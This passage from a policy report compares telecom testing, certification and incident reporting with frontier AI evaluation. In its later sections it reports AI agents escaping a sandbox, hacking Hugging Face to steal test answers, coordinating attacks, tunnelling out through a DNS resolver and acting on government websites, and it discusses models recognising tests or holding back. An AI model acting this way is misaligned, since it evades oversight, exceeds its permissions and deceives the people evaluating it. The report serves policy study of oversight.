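| Last submissions | July 2019 | February 2029 |
| Last evaluation reports | February 2020 | October 2029 |
| Decision on the technologies | June 2020 | February 2030 |

The 5G process took a little over four years from invitation to decision, and the 6G process should take more than five. This suits the industry, because manufacturers want a stable target and operators keep their networks for a decade or more. Much of that time is for designing the technology rather than evaluating it. But the evaluators' reports still arrive seven or eight months after the last submission, too late for an AI developer that plans to release a model in two months.

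### Why video coding worked

The ITU shares another long-running evaluation system, for video coding, with ISO and IEC. A video format is a set of rules for shrinking a film into a file or stream that any compatible device can play. Joint teams from the three organisations produced the formats H.264 in 2003, H.265 in 2013 and H.266 in 2020.

For the H.265 video compression standard, the ITU and ISO/IEC issued a call for proposals in January 2010 and received 27. Competitors had to compress the same set of videos to the same sizes, and viewers then scored the pictures. In many of the tests, the best proposals matched the quality of H.264 with about half the data, although they needed between two and ten times as much computation.

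The team combined parts of several proposals into a common test model and then considered changes one at a time. Anyone who suggested a change had to test it under "common test conditions", meaning the same videos and quality settings as everyone else, and report how much data it saved. Another participant, often from a rival company, then ran the software to check the result. The text was ready in January 2013, three years after the call.

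This worked partly because the goal was measurable. Engineers could disagree about whether a 2% saving justified a more complicated chip, but the saving itself was hard to dispute. Because everyone used the same test videos, no company could choose clips that favored its own method. Engineers might still tune their methods to those videos, which is also a risk with AI benchmarks, so the 2010 call told competitors not to use them to train large coding tables.

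Companies also had strong commercial reasons to take part. A film studio, a chip maker and a television manufacturer all benefit if every device can play the same file, and a company whose patented method enters the standard can earn royalties from it. The incentive to earn royalties later caused trouble when the owners of H.265 patents split into several groups that charged separately. In 2015, Google, Netflix, Amazon, Microsoft and others founded an alliance that produced a royalty-free rival. The evaluators had identified good technology but could not make companies accept the price of using it.

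The same approach can work for some AI systems. The ITU and ISO/IEC have used it for JPEG AI, an image format based on machine learning, because file size and picture quality can be measured whether a person or a neural network designed the method. But AI developers do not need to agree on one chatbot. Rival developers might want to expose flaws in each other's models, as video companies checked each other's claims, but they would need access, and few developers would give a competitor an unreleased model.

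### The attempt to benchmark medical AI

The ITU's closest precedent for testing AI models is a focus group on AI for health, which it ran with the World Health Organization (WHO) from July 2018 to 2023. The chair, Berlin engineer Thomas Wiegand, had helped lead the work on video coding, and the group's plan had much in common with it.

Suppose several companies sell software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each reports high accuracy, but only on its own photographs. The focus group wanted doctors to assemble a new set of photographs with confirmed diagnoses and keep it secret, so no company could train its model on it. Companies would submit their models to a secure platform, which would run them on the hidden photographs and return comparable scores.

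The group set up more than 20 topic groups, on subjects from tuberculosis to snakebite, to define the tasks, data and scoring for each medical problem. Other members wrote guidance on ethics, regulation and clinical evaluation, and volunteers developed open-source software for an assessment platform. The topic group on symptom checkers built a working prototype, but initially ran it with toy models its members had written.

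Benchmarking of real models remained small in scale. The best-documented trials, published in 2020, applied the group's audit method to three models: one for diabetic eye disease, one for Alzheimer's disease and one for classifying blood cells in leukaemia. The trials covered bias, robustness and how well people could interpret the results. They were a useful test of the method but fell far short of the broad comparison of competing products that the group had set out to create.

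Money and incentives probably explain much of the gap. ITU focus groups depend on participants who bring their own funding. Medical test data are expensive because specialists have to label them, and privacy law makes them hard to share across borders. Each disease also needs its own test set, which becomes less useful as developers learn from repeated scores. A company needed a medical regulator's approval to sell its software, and a good ITU score could not replace that approval.

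The successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, also includes the World Intellectual Property Organization. According to ITU's *Report on the implementation of the strategic plan* (2026), the initiative has produced assessment frameworks and "reference implementations", which are worked examples that national medicine regulators can adapt. It also helps poorer countries take part. Supporting national regulators is a more modest aim than running a global benchmarking service, and probably a more realistic one, since the regulators already have legal power over the products.

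Medicine is an imperfect comparison for frontier AI. Patient privacy is less of a problem in a hacking test, for example, and medical benchmarks usually have a known right answer. But the focus group had WHO's backing, five years and a technically strong chair, and still did not get hidden-data testing to work on a large scale.

### Staff, money and computers

The ITU's regular budget for 2025 was 164.3 million Swiss francs. According to the ITU, an internal review that year identified over 40 staff as "active AI curators". These are people involved in the AI for Good programme, and not necessarily engineers who could test a model.

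In March 2026 the ITU secretariat asked for 1 million francs from the previous year's surplus to support AI work. The first version of the request was vague, mentioning partnerships, programme delivery and "technical dialogue". Council members wanted to know exactly how the secretariat would spend the money.

The revised version, ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026), specified that the money would pay for 18 consultants and short-term project staff in 2026 and 2027. Their tasks would include media work, fundraising, administrative support, upkeep of a standards database, machine learning competitions and start-up contests. None of the 18 would test a frontier model. The sum averages about 55,000 francs per person over two years, so most of the contracts must be short or part-time.

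The Council approved the money in May. In the resolution ITU published, the Council also told the Secretary-General to give the Doha conference a report on AI for Good's finances and how to sustain the platform.

Council members disagreed about whether AI work should have more secure funding. Several thought a dedicated AI fund would be premature and wanted to keep funding the work through voluntary contributions, according to ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026). Others doubted that donations could sustain the ITU's ambitions, and one warned that donors often earmark their contributions. Some contributions are small. ITU (2026) lists 20,000 francs from Innovate Australia as sponsorship for the 2025 summit.

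Donations would also be an awkward way to fund evaluations. Google's charitable arm is a partner in ITU training for schoolteachers. That is harmless in itself, but an ITU laboratory that tested Google's models would have to keep its funding separate from such partnerships.

The ITU's AI for Good Sandbox gives researchers, companies and officials shared computers, open datasets and models, which are suitable for learning and small experiments. Frontier evaluators need enough computing power to run a large model through thousands of long tasks, and a secure place to store the model. The 2026 request for AI money covered neither, nor did it cover staff with security clearance. Clearance would be difficult for a UN agency because national governments grant it, and China would not automatically clear an expert whom the United States had cleared.

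The ITU's own engineers do carry out one demanding technical examination. Before a country can register the frequencies and orbits for a satellite network, they check its filing against the radio treaty. The treaty gives them four months for one important step, but by 2026 that step was taking about 14 months. Their bureau's director told the ITU Council that it had received filings for about 200,000 satellites in December 2025, and that another operator had since announced plans to file for a million. The bureau's software ran on outdated servers, and some of its systems depended on one person's knowledge.

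The Council gave the bureau 1 million francs for temporary staff to reduce the backlog and 1.3 million for software. The director said that new engineers might need up to a year to become fully effective. The ITU faced these delays in work it has done for decades, with clear legal authority and fees from applicants. It would have none of these advantages when starting a laboratory to evaluate frontier AI.

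### Organising tests or running them

In the 5G process, the ITU wrote down the requirements, set deadlines, registered the evaluators, gave them a place to compare results and made the final decision. It did not need a radio laboratory. The evaluators brought the expertise and paid for the work, and the proponents supplied detailed technical information because they wanted approval.

The ITU could organise some AI tests in much the same way. AI security institutes and university laboratories could register as evaluation groups, run an agreed test on the same version of a model, and submit their results in a common format. ITU staff could publish the results side by side and ask the groups to explain any differences. The ITU would need a few capable technical staff to spot poor reports, but far fewer than if it ran the tests itself.

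This would let more countries take part. An African group evaluated 5G proposals alongside groups from countries with much larger telecom industries. A similar group for AI could learn a great deal by repeating another laboratory's tests on a public model. But the developer of an unreleased model would decide how much access the group got, and would gain no radio spectrum or compatibility with other products in return.

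If the ITU ran the tests itself, it would have to compete with AI companies for specialists, and none of its three evaluation systems has prepared it to run a laboratory. The health project came closest, but its successor has left the testing to others.

The incentives also differ. A company that proposed a 5G technology wanted evaluators to find its best performance, but an AI developer may prefer a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, because a high score could delay the release. A coordinator that only collected reports could easily conclude that a model was safe when the test wasn't thorough enough to reveal its dangerous abilities.

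### Which frontier tests resemble a radio threshold

A radio threshold is useful because everyone measures the same quantity, the test can be public, and the technology behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Frontier AI tests vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Test | What evaluators can measure | Could the test be public? | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
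| Refusing harmful requests | Share of a fixed list refused | In part | Different wording may succeed |
| Hacking a practice network | Whether the model reached the target | The method, but not the tasks | How hard the testers tried |
| Deception | Lies or concealment in staged situations | In part | The model may recognise the test |
| Help with weapons | How much better people do with the model | Very little of it | Testers cannot safely attempt the real thing |
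| Autonomous research | Tasks completed or time saved | In part | Results depend on the developer's tools and data |

Refusal tests come closest to a test that different laboratories can repeat. Ten laboratories could send the same 1,000 requests to the same version of a chatbot, apply the same scoring rules and expect similar results. The ITU could set a threshold, such as refusing 99% of the requests, and ask evaluation groups to check whether a chatbot meets it. But a high score would show only that the safeguards worked against those requests, and attackers could write others.

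Hacking tests also have a clear result, since the model either reaches the protected file or it doesn't. A standard could fix the number of attempts, the tools and the time limit, much as the 5G method fixed the distance between masts, but it could not fix the skill of the people who write the instructions and build the software around the model. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same rules and get very different scores. For this kind of danger the higher score is usually more informative, so averaging the two would be misleading.

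Tests for deception can be unreliable because a capable model, unlike a radio signal, may detect that a situation looks staged and behave better than it otherwise would. Ordinary software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, recognising official emissions tests and reducing pollution only while the tests lasted. Investigators caught the company by measuring emissions on the road. Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic or look for internal signs that the model is treating the situation as a test, but they have no agreed unit of deception to put in a table of minimum requirements.

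Evaluators can, in principle, measure how much a model helps people build weapons. They can give one group of novices the model and another only ordinary search tools, then compare how far each gets with a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. These trials are slow and expensive, and experts have to judge how well the substitute predicts the real thing. The details are also dangerous to share, so it would be reckless for the ITU to follow its practice of posting submissions for everyone to read, which helped keep the 5G evaluators honest.

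Autonomous research is hard to evaluate for a different reason. Evaluators can measure how well a model improves a small AI system, but the greater concern is whether it could speed up a whole laboratory's work. That depends on the developer's private code, its computers and how its researchers divide tasks between people and machines. A fixed public task would miss most of this, and a good answer would require months of the company's internal records. The 5G evaluators could work from a document because the proponents had described everything that mattered in it. Evaluators of autonomous research would have to go into the developer's offices, which outsiders have so far done only by invitation.

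## From a published standard to a tested model

ISO and IEC write standards, but they do not test products or issue certificates. Laboratories and certifiers do that work, known as conformity assessment, and most of them are private companies that charge the manufacturer. For phones and other radio equipment, a telecom regulator accepts their results and can punish cheating. A government that wanted independent tests of frontier models could try to set up the same system.

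### The organisations in the chain

Before a regulator relies on a laboratory, an accreditor has to confirm that the laboratory is competent to do a specific kind of test. The accreditor's assessors check the laboratory's methods, instruments, staff and records, and watch some of the measurements. A laboratory accredited for radio tests would need a separate assessment before anyone accepted its battery tests. Certifiers need accreditation too, mainly to show that they review evidence competently and impartially.

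| Organisation | Its job | Standard it must meet | Number the US regulator recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditor | Checks laboratories | ISO/IEC 17011 | 4 in the United States, 24 abroad |
| Laboratory | Tests the product | ISO/IEC 17025 | 603 |
| Certifier | Reviews the test report and issues the certificate | ISO/IEC 17065 | 39 |

The numbers come from the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), an order that tightened the rules for all three. NIST, which houses the US government's AI testers, designates the American certifiers. Countries can sign mutual recognition agreements, under which each accepts test results from the other's laboratories.

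### How a phone gets approved

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new phone in the United States chooses an accredited laboratory and pays it to test the phone. The laboratory measures how strongly the phone transmits, whether its signals stray into other frequency bands and how much radio energy the user's body absorbs. Each measurement has a limit, such as 1.6 watts per kilogram of tissue for energy absorbed by the head. Laboratories follow the same procedures, so a phone that passes at a laboratory in one country should also pass at one in another.

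The manufacturer then chooses a certifier, which reviews the report and grants approval on the FCC's behalf. The FCC publishes the file, apart from any confidential parts. FCC staff used to process these applications, but in 1998 the agency decided to hand the work to private certifiers so that its staff could spend more time on enforcement.

FCC engineers still review products whose technology is too new for reliable test methods. The agency publishes a list of these products, and certifiers must consult the agency before approving one. The engineers can question the test results and ask for a sample. In one order, the FCC says this review typically takes two to six weeks but also mentions waits of several months.

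After approved products go on sale, the certifier has to audit a share of them, normally 5% of the year's approvals. It must tell the FCC immediately if one fails. The FCC can revoke the approval, fine the manufacturer or have the equipment seized. In 2024 it proposed the maximum fine for a Chinese doorbell camera manufacturer, which it accused of making false statements in its application. The FCC complains that some foreign companies have escaped penalties because it could not serve legal papers on them in time.

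The FCC (2024) counted 33,925 authorisations in 2023. IB-Lenhardt's *KL-Certification ranks first in FCC TCB data for 2025*, an analysis by a certifier's parent company, counted 43,131 in 2025, with five certifiers responsible for about 47% of them. The two counts may use different methods, so they are only a rough guide to growth. Private companies do most of the work, but they cannot continue for long without the regulator. Only 31 approvals came through in October 2025, when a shutdown closed much of the US government.

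The audits have two weaknesses. Certifiers check products they approved themselves, and they can request samples from the manufacturer, which could send unusually good ones. In 2023, one certifier missed the audit deadline and two miscounted their grants, although the FCC said compliance had improved overall.

A laboratory that fails too many phones may also lose customers to a more lenient one. Sometimes the laboratory and the certifier have the same owner. The FCC considered banning certifiers from reviewing tests by laboratories that share their owner, but has not adopted the ban. Competitors provide some protection because they can buy a phone they suspect breaks the rules, test it and complain.

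### Where the laboratory is

In 2025, laboratories in China tested 82% of the electronics in the FCC's programme and American laboratories tested about 4%, according to The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). FCC chair Brendan Carr blames a 2015 rule change that let the agency recognise laboratories in countries without a mutual recognition agreement with the United States. Laboratories in China had to meet the same ISO/IEC standard as American ones, and American organisations accredited them.

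But accreditors do not consider national security. In an earlier order with the same title (May 2025), the FCC decided to stop recognising laboratories and certifiers owned or controlled by "prohibited entities", which include foreign adversary governments, Huawei and other companies on US security lists. It began enforcing the rule that September. A stake of 10% counts as ownership, and every laboratory must report any holding of 5% or more.

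Twenty-three laboratories had lost or failed to obtain recognition under these rules by April 2026. One belonged to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is trying to turn the ITU's benchmark for foundation models into a testing system. Others were joint ventures with well-known Western testing companies.

On 29 October 2026, the FCC went further and voted unanimously to exclude all laboratories in China from the programme (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*). The ban starts on 1 December 2028 and also covers laboratories in other countries that do not give American laboratories equal treatment. If the number of new devices stays the same, laboratories outside China will have to test more than five times as many as they did in 2025.

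Carr says the countries concerned refuse any reciprocal agreement. China's commerce ministry says it repeatedly proposed talks on such an agreement and that Washington responded negatively, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026). The ministry has threatened to retaliate.

Laboratories see secret products months before release, so the FCC's concern about theft is reasonable. But one example in its 2026 order is weak. The FCC cites how closely Chinese phones resembled the iPhone X by April 2018, when the iPhone X had already been on sale for five months.

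The United States decided it could not rely on laboratories in China for radio testing, even though that field has agreed methods, public reports and decades of practice. It is unlikely to accept a Chinese laboratory's finding that a Chinese model is bad at hacking, and China has no more reason to trust an American laboratory. An international standard for AI laboratories would help the two governments compare methods, but it would not settle which country's laboratories to trust.

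### A certificate for the company

AI developers can already get an accredited certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers only how a company manages AI. The auditor reads the company's policies, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. The company has to show, for example, that someone is responsible for AI risks and that staff assess a system's likely effects on people and follow up on problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

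Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, which accredits Anthropic's certifier, also accredits radio laboratories for the FCC. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have announced certificates for particular AI services, such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

None of these audits requires the auditor to find out what a model can do. An auditor might check that the company has a procedure for testing hacking ability and that staff followed it, without running any tests or judging whether the company's tests were hard enough. Anthropic's certificate was 15 months old when the company restricted Mythos Preview over its hacking ability. The model's new skills gave the auditor no reason to withdraw the certificate, because the company's procedures may have worked as the standard requires.

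Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar point about ISO/IEC 27001, an older standard for managing information security. They argue that it covers how a company works, whereas AI rules also have to cover how a model behaves, including with prompts that nobody tried during certification. They propose a machine-readable label for each system, updated as the system changes. The label's core measures would be bias, energy use and the origin of the data, so a government worried about cyberattacks would learn little from it.

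ISO/IEC 42001 still has some value for governments. A company that cannot say who is in charge of AI risk will probably handle an incident badly, and the audit should reveal that gap. Certification would be a reasonable minimum requirement for government suppliers, provided officials do not treat it as a test of the model.

### A frontier model in the same chain

Suppose a developer took an unreleased model to an accredited laboratory, as a manufacturer does with a phone. The laboratory could report that the model broke into 14 of 20 practice networks, with 100 attempts at each. A certifier would then have to decide whether 14 was too many, and no standard sets a limit. SC 42's planned specification on testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, will deliberately omit such limits. Developers set their own, but a certifier that used them would let each company choose the limit for its own certification.

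Even with an agreed limit, the certificate might soon be out of date. Phones change after approval too, but the FCC allows many changes without a new application if they do not affect the radio, and engineers can usually tell whether they do. AI engineers have no reliable way to tell which changes will affect a dangerous ability. Better software around a model, or access to a new tool, can let it do more even if the model itself stays the same.

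Under the EU's AI Act, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines agents whose behaviour drifts during use, for instance because they store memories or adjust to feedback. It concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider cannot trace that drift. This conclusion concerns the Act's high-risk systems, but a certifier of frontier models would have the same problem, since it would not know whether the agent in use was still the one it had approved.

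Secrecy is also harder to manage. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, has a working copy, whereas a thief with a prototype phone still needs a factory to copy it. Evaluators can avoid holding the weights by testing on the developer's computers, but the developer could then watch the tests and train later models to do well on them, unless the two sides agreed on technical protections.

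Reports on whether a model can help build weapons would also have to stay secret, unlike a phone's test report. Accreditors would have to keep the same secrets, because they cannot judge a laboratory's biological weapons tests without seeing them. Their assessors would therefore need specialist knowledge and probably security clearance.

Few organisations can do these tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. These studies are far more demanding than a phone test, so that number can't fairly be compared with the FCC's 43,000 approvals a year. But accreditation works best when there are many laboratories to compare and accreditors can hire assessors who have done such testing themselves. Most people who know how to draw out a frontier model's full abilities work for developers, government institutes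 or a few small specialist groups.

### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a phone, an AI model may recognize that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

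The figure does not show that suspecting a test made the model behave better. The model may have considered the possibility and dismissed it. It may also have the same suspicion when it works for real customers, in which case its behaviour in the test could still be a fair guide. To find out whether the suspicion affects its behaviour, evaluators would have to compare cases where it suspects a test with cases where it does not. If the model was suspicious 96% of the time, they would have very few cases without suspicion.

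A certifier now has two possible explanations for a good result. The model may be reliable, or it may have noticed that it was being tested and behaved accordingly. Repeating the same test in ten laboratories would not show which is true, although agreement between laboratories is normally strong evidence that a measurement is right.

Tests of ability are less vulnerable, but only when the model succeeds. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, even if it suspected it was being tested. If it fails, it may lack the skill or may have held back. Certifiers would therefore have most reason to doubt low scores, which are the ones that would earn a developer its certificate.

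One response is to rely less on tests before release. *Loss of Oversight*, an AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, distinguishes auditing a model before deployment from monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. A certifier could sample records of a model's actual use, much as the FCC's certifiers sample phones already on sale. The certifier would need the developer's cooperation and strict privacy rules, because those records include users' conversations. Sampling would also come too late for a government that wants to delay a dangerous release, because the model would already be in use.

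### The case for private evaluators

Accredited private evaluators could still be useful if governments did not ask them to issue certificates. They could run the tests and send their reports to a government institute, which would decide what the results meant. The FCC already does something similar for new radio technologies. It uses private laboratories before test methods have matured, and its own engineers review the results.

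The leading developers release perhaps a few dozen important models a year, so a government institute could read every evaluation report in full, which the FCC could not do with 43,000 devices. Government testers could then concentrate on the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, and leave tests that need no secret information to private evaluators. Accreditation could exclude evaluators with poor records, inadequate security or undisclosed financial ties to a developer, though it would not prove that an accredited evaluator's conclusions were right.

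Accreditors could also test an evaluator's skill directly. They could train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then give the evaluator the model but not the password. An evaluator that failed to find the ability would need to improve before anyone relied on its low scores. Radio laboratories do a simpler version of this when they measure the same device and compare results. The test would need regular updating, because a model trained to hide one ability may be easier to expose than one that hides abilities without having been deliberately trained to.

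There are so few AI developers that an evaluator that lost one client might lose a large part of its income, so the pressure to please clients could be stronger than it is in phone testing. A regulator could avoid the worst of this pressure by collecting fees from all developers and assigning the evaluators itself. It could also copy the confidential channel that the FCC is creating for people in the industry to report suspected cheating. The regulator would not have to be a telecom regulator, and the FCC's authority over AI models is disputed.

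Illinois will provide some evidence when annual independent audits of large frontier developers begin there in 2028. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The requirement should give evaluators steady work and a reason to hire and train staff. It would also give developers less reason to refuse access altogether, though they could still dispute how much access the auditor needed.

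The first audits are due in just over a year, but SC 42's specification on testing generative AI may not appear until late 2027 or later. The first auditors will probably have to use methods from developers, government institutes and their own staff. This could still work, since the FCC uses immature methods to approve new technologies every year, but the FCC has engineers who can question the results. Illinois would need access to similar expertise, perhaps by borrowing it from a federal agency or a university.

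If auditors only check whether a developer followed its own safety procedures, the result will resemble an ISO/IEC 42001 audit with more attention to frontier risks. To find out whether those procedures missed something important about the model, auditors would have to run their own tests or at least repeat some of the developer's.

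## Coordinating incidents: interference, outages and AI failures

Tests and audits miss some failures, so governments also need to hear about incidents and warn anyone else at risk. In telecom, governments complain to each other about radio interference, phone companies report outages to their regulator, and mobile operators share security flaws through a trade association. None of these arrangements would have covered an OpenAI model that reached the internet without permission in September 2026, and AI incident laws probably did not cover it either.

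### Complaints about radio interference

Harmful interference is a radio emission that endangers a safety service, such as air navigation, or seriously disrupts an authorised one. Suppose a Swedish satellite operator finds that a stronger signal is drowning out its broadcasts. It tells the Swedish regulator, which tries to locate the source and writes to the government of the country the signal comes from. The ITU's Radio Regulations provide a standard form for such complaints, with fields for details such as the signal's frequency, times and strength.

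The other government must acknowledge the complaint as soon as possible. It must act immediately if the interference affects a safety service, but otherwise it has no fixed deadline. If the two governments cannot settle the matter, Sweden can ask the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau for help. The bureau's staff help identify the source, seek the other government's cooperation and prepare a report for the Radio Regulations Board, which usually meets three times a year.

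The board can find that a country has broken the rules and ask it to stop, but it cannot fine anyone or switch off a transmitter. It publishes its decisions and names the countries involved, so the main penalty is embarrassment.

This procedure is often enough. Much interference is accidental, for example from a badly pointed antenna, and both governments want to fix it because each may need the other's help next time. The procedure works far less well when a government causes the interference deliberately or sympathises with whoever does.

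### Starlink in Iran, and Russian jamming

In 2023 Iran complained that people on its territory were using Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, without its permission. The complaint concerned unauthorised transmissions rather than interference, but it went to the same board. Iran directed it at the United States, where SpaceX is based, and at Norway, which had registered frequencies for Starlink with the ITU.

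The board sided with Iran, and in March 2024 it pressed both governments to have the terminals in Iran disabled. Iranians were still using smuggled terminals in January 2026, when their government shut down the internet during protests and tried to jam the terminals' signals and confiscate the equipment.

Many people will be glad that the ruling had so little effect, since the terminals let Iranians get around censorship. A complaints procedure like this for AI would attract similar cases. A government could use it to report a chatbot for leaking medical records, but also for answering questions about a banned opposition party.

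The board has had no more success with jamming. In 2024 Ukraine, France, Sweden, the Netherlands and Luxembourg complained about interference with their satellites. In one case, the interference had replaced a children's television channel with Russian propaganda. Engineers traced signals to the areas of Moscow, Kaliningrad and Pavlovka, but Russia said it had found no source. In June 2024 the board called the interference unacceptable and asked Russia to stop any deliberate interference at once.

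Finland and the Baltic states also complained about jamming of the satellite navigation that aircraft and ships rely on. In March 2025 the ITU and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping issued a joint statement of concern. Aircraft over the Baltic continued to lose their satellite signals afterwards.

The ITU's Constitution also leaves member states free to run military radio installations, although they should avoid harmful interference as far as possible. Governments would probably insist on a similar exception for military AI, which could exclude some of the most dangerous incidents from coordination.

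### Outage reports to the FCC

The FCC measures the size of a phone outage in user-minutes, the number of people it could affect multiplied by its length in minutes. A company has to report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and reaches 900,000 user-minutes. An outage that affects 30,000 people for half an hour just meets the threshold, as does one that affects 10,000 people for an hour and a half. Failures that affect emergency calls have their own reporting criteria.

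Most phone companies must send a first notice within two hours of discovering a reportable outage. This notice needs only basic facts, such as when the outage began, where it is and which services are down. A fuller report follows within three days. The final report, due within 30 days, gives the cause and what the company has done to prevent a repeat. Companies that carry emergency calls must also warn the affected call centres within 30 minutes, so that the centres can give the public another number.

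The FCC presumes these reports are confidential, because an attacker could use them to find weaknesses in a network. It shares them with the Department of Homeland Security, and other federal and state agencies can apply to read the ones that concern them. It can also publish its own findings. After an AT&T outage in February 2024 that lasted at least 12 hours, the FCC reported that a configuration error had blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to emergency services.

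Companies that break the FCC's rules can face fines. In 2024 AT&T agreed to pay $950,000 over an earlier outage in which emergency calls failed and the company did not warn call centres in time. The sum is trivial for AT&T, but the FCC can also demand documents and question engineers, which the ITU's board cannot do.

### Security flaws in mobile networks

A single mobile operator cannot fix a flaw in a shared standard. Since 2017, researchers have been able to report such flaws in confidence to the GSMA, the mobile operators' association. A panel of industry experts assesses each report. The GSMA then briefs the companies that need to act, contacts the relevant standards body if the standard has to change, and agrees with the researcher on when to publish. It refers flaws in a single company's product to that company.

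In 2019, the security company AdaptiveMobile found that attackers were sending coded text messages that made some SIM cards reveal a phone's location. It told the GSMA, which alerted operators before AdaptiveMobile made the attack public that September. Operators could then block the messages, but a surveillance company had already been using the method for at least two years.

The GSMA cannot require operators to install a fix, and nobody has to report flaws to it. Researchers report flaws partly for recognition, because the GSMA publishes a list of those who have helped.

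| | Interference (ITU) | Outages (FCC) | Shared flaws (GSMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Harm to a radio service | 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes, or effects on emergency calls | A weakness in shared mobile technology |
| Report | Details of the signal and its likely source | Short notice, then two fuller reports | Technical description of the flaw |
| Recipient | The government responsible for the transmitter, then the ITU | The FCC | The GSMA, then affected companies |
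| Deadline | None for most cases | 2 hours, 3 days and 30 days | Agreed case by case |
| Confidentiality | The board publishes its decisions | Presumed | Until the agreed date |
| Sanction | None beyond publicity | Fines | None |

### What AI developers have to report

California's SB 53 was the first of the three state laws on frontier AI incidents to take effect, in January 2026. A large developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert law enforcement or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the nature of the incident and whether it involved the use of a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation,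 according to O'Melveny, another law firm.

New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027, and a similar Illinois law starts at the same time. All three states define a critical safety incident identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its developer to escape controls or monitoring. It applies only if the developer was not running a test designed to produce that behaviour and the incident also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

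An attack in July 2026 showed how much this definition leaves out. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, one unreleased, with some safeguards turned off. Agents running on the models broke out of their sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to coordinate, and that 700 joined the attack.

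At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Nobody had died or been injured. Arnold and Llerena had concluded more cautiously that OpenAI was arguably exempt, because it was unclear whether the agents had deceived the company and whether the attack showed a greater risk of catastrophe. To answer such questions, investigators often need the details that a reporting law is supposed to supply.

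In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, the governor ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice adds deadlines for a first report:

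| Type of incident | Deadline under the EU code |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days |

Developers that follow the code also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European rules resemble the FCC's staged reporting more closely than the other AI rules do.

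### Common forms and foreign governments

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. Seven of its 29 fields are mandatory for anyone who uses it, but no government or company has to do so. The framework does not set up an office to receive the reports.

Standards bodies are working on formats too. SC 42 has AI incident reporting on its programme, and ETSI has worked on an "AI Common Incident Expression" that computers could exchange. They can build on existing cybersecurity standards, including an ISO/IEC standard for disclosing vulnerabilities and a format for describing computer security incidents that the ITU adopted more than a decade ago. A shared format would let a developer describe an incident the same way to California, New York and the EU, but it would not require any of them to inform the Australian government.

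No international body has the duty to pass AI incident reports from one country to another. The ITU once backed ITU-IMPACT, a centre for sharing warnings about cyberthreats, but it has nothing similar for AI. California can share its reports with the US federal government. The AI Act lets the European Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them, and Arnold and Llerena recommend using this provision. Both arrangements are optional, and neither guarantees that a victim in another country will be told about an incident.

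Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions on government websites in the United States and Australia. Reuters linked the company to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, months before the public learned of the hijacking. According to TechRadar, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended.

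*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote, predicts that many governments will want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. Under current US state laws, these governments would depend on the developer, a journalist or a willing California official for this information.

### The escape of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent on a task that involved searching for information. The agent should have had no internet access, but it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses behind website names. It used the resolver to send queries to a public chatbot.

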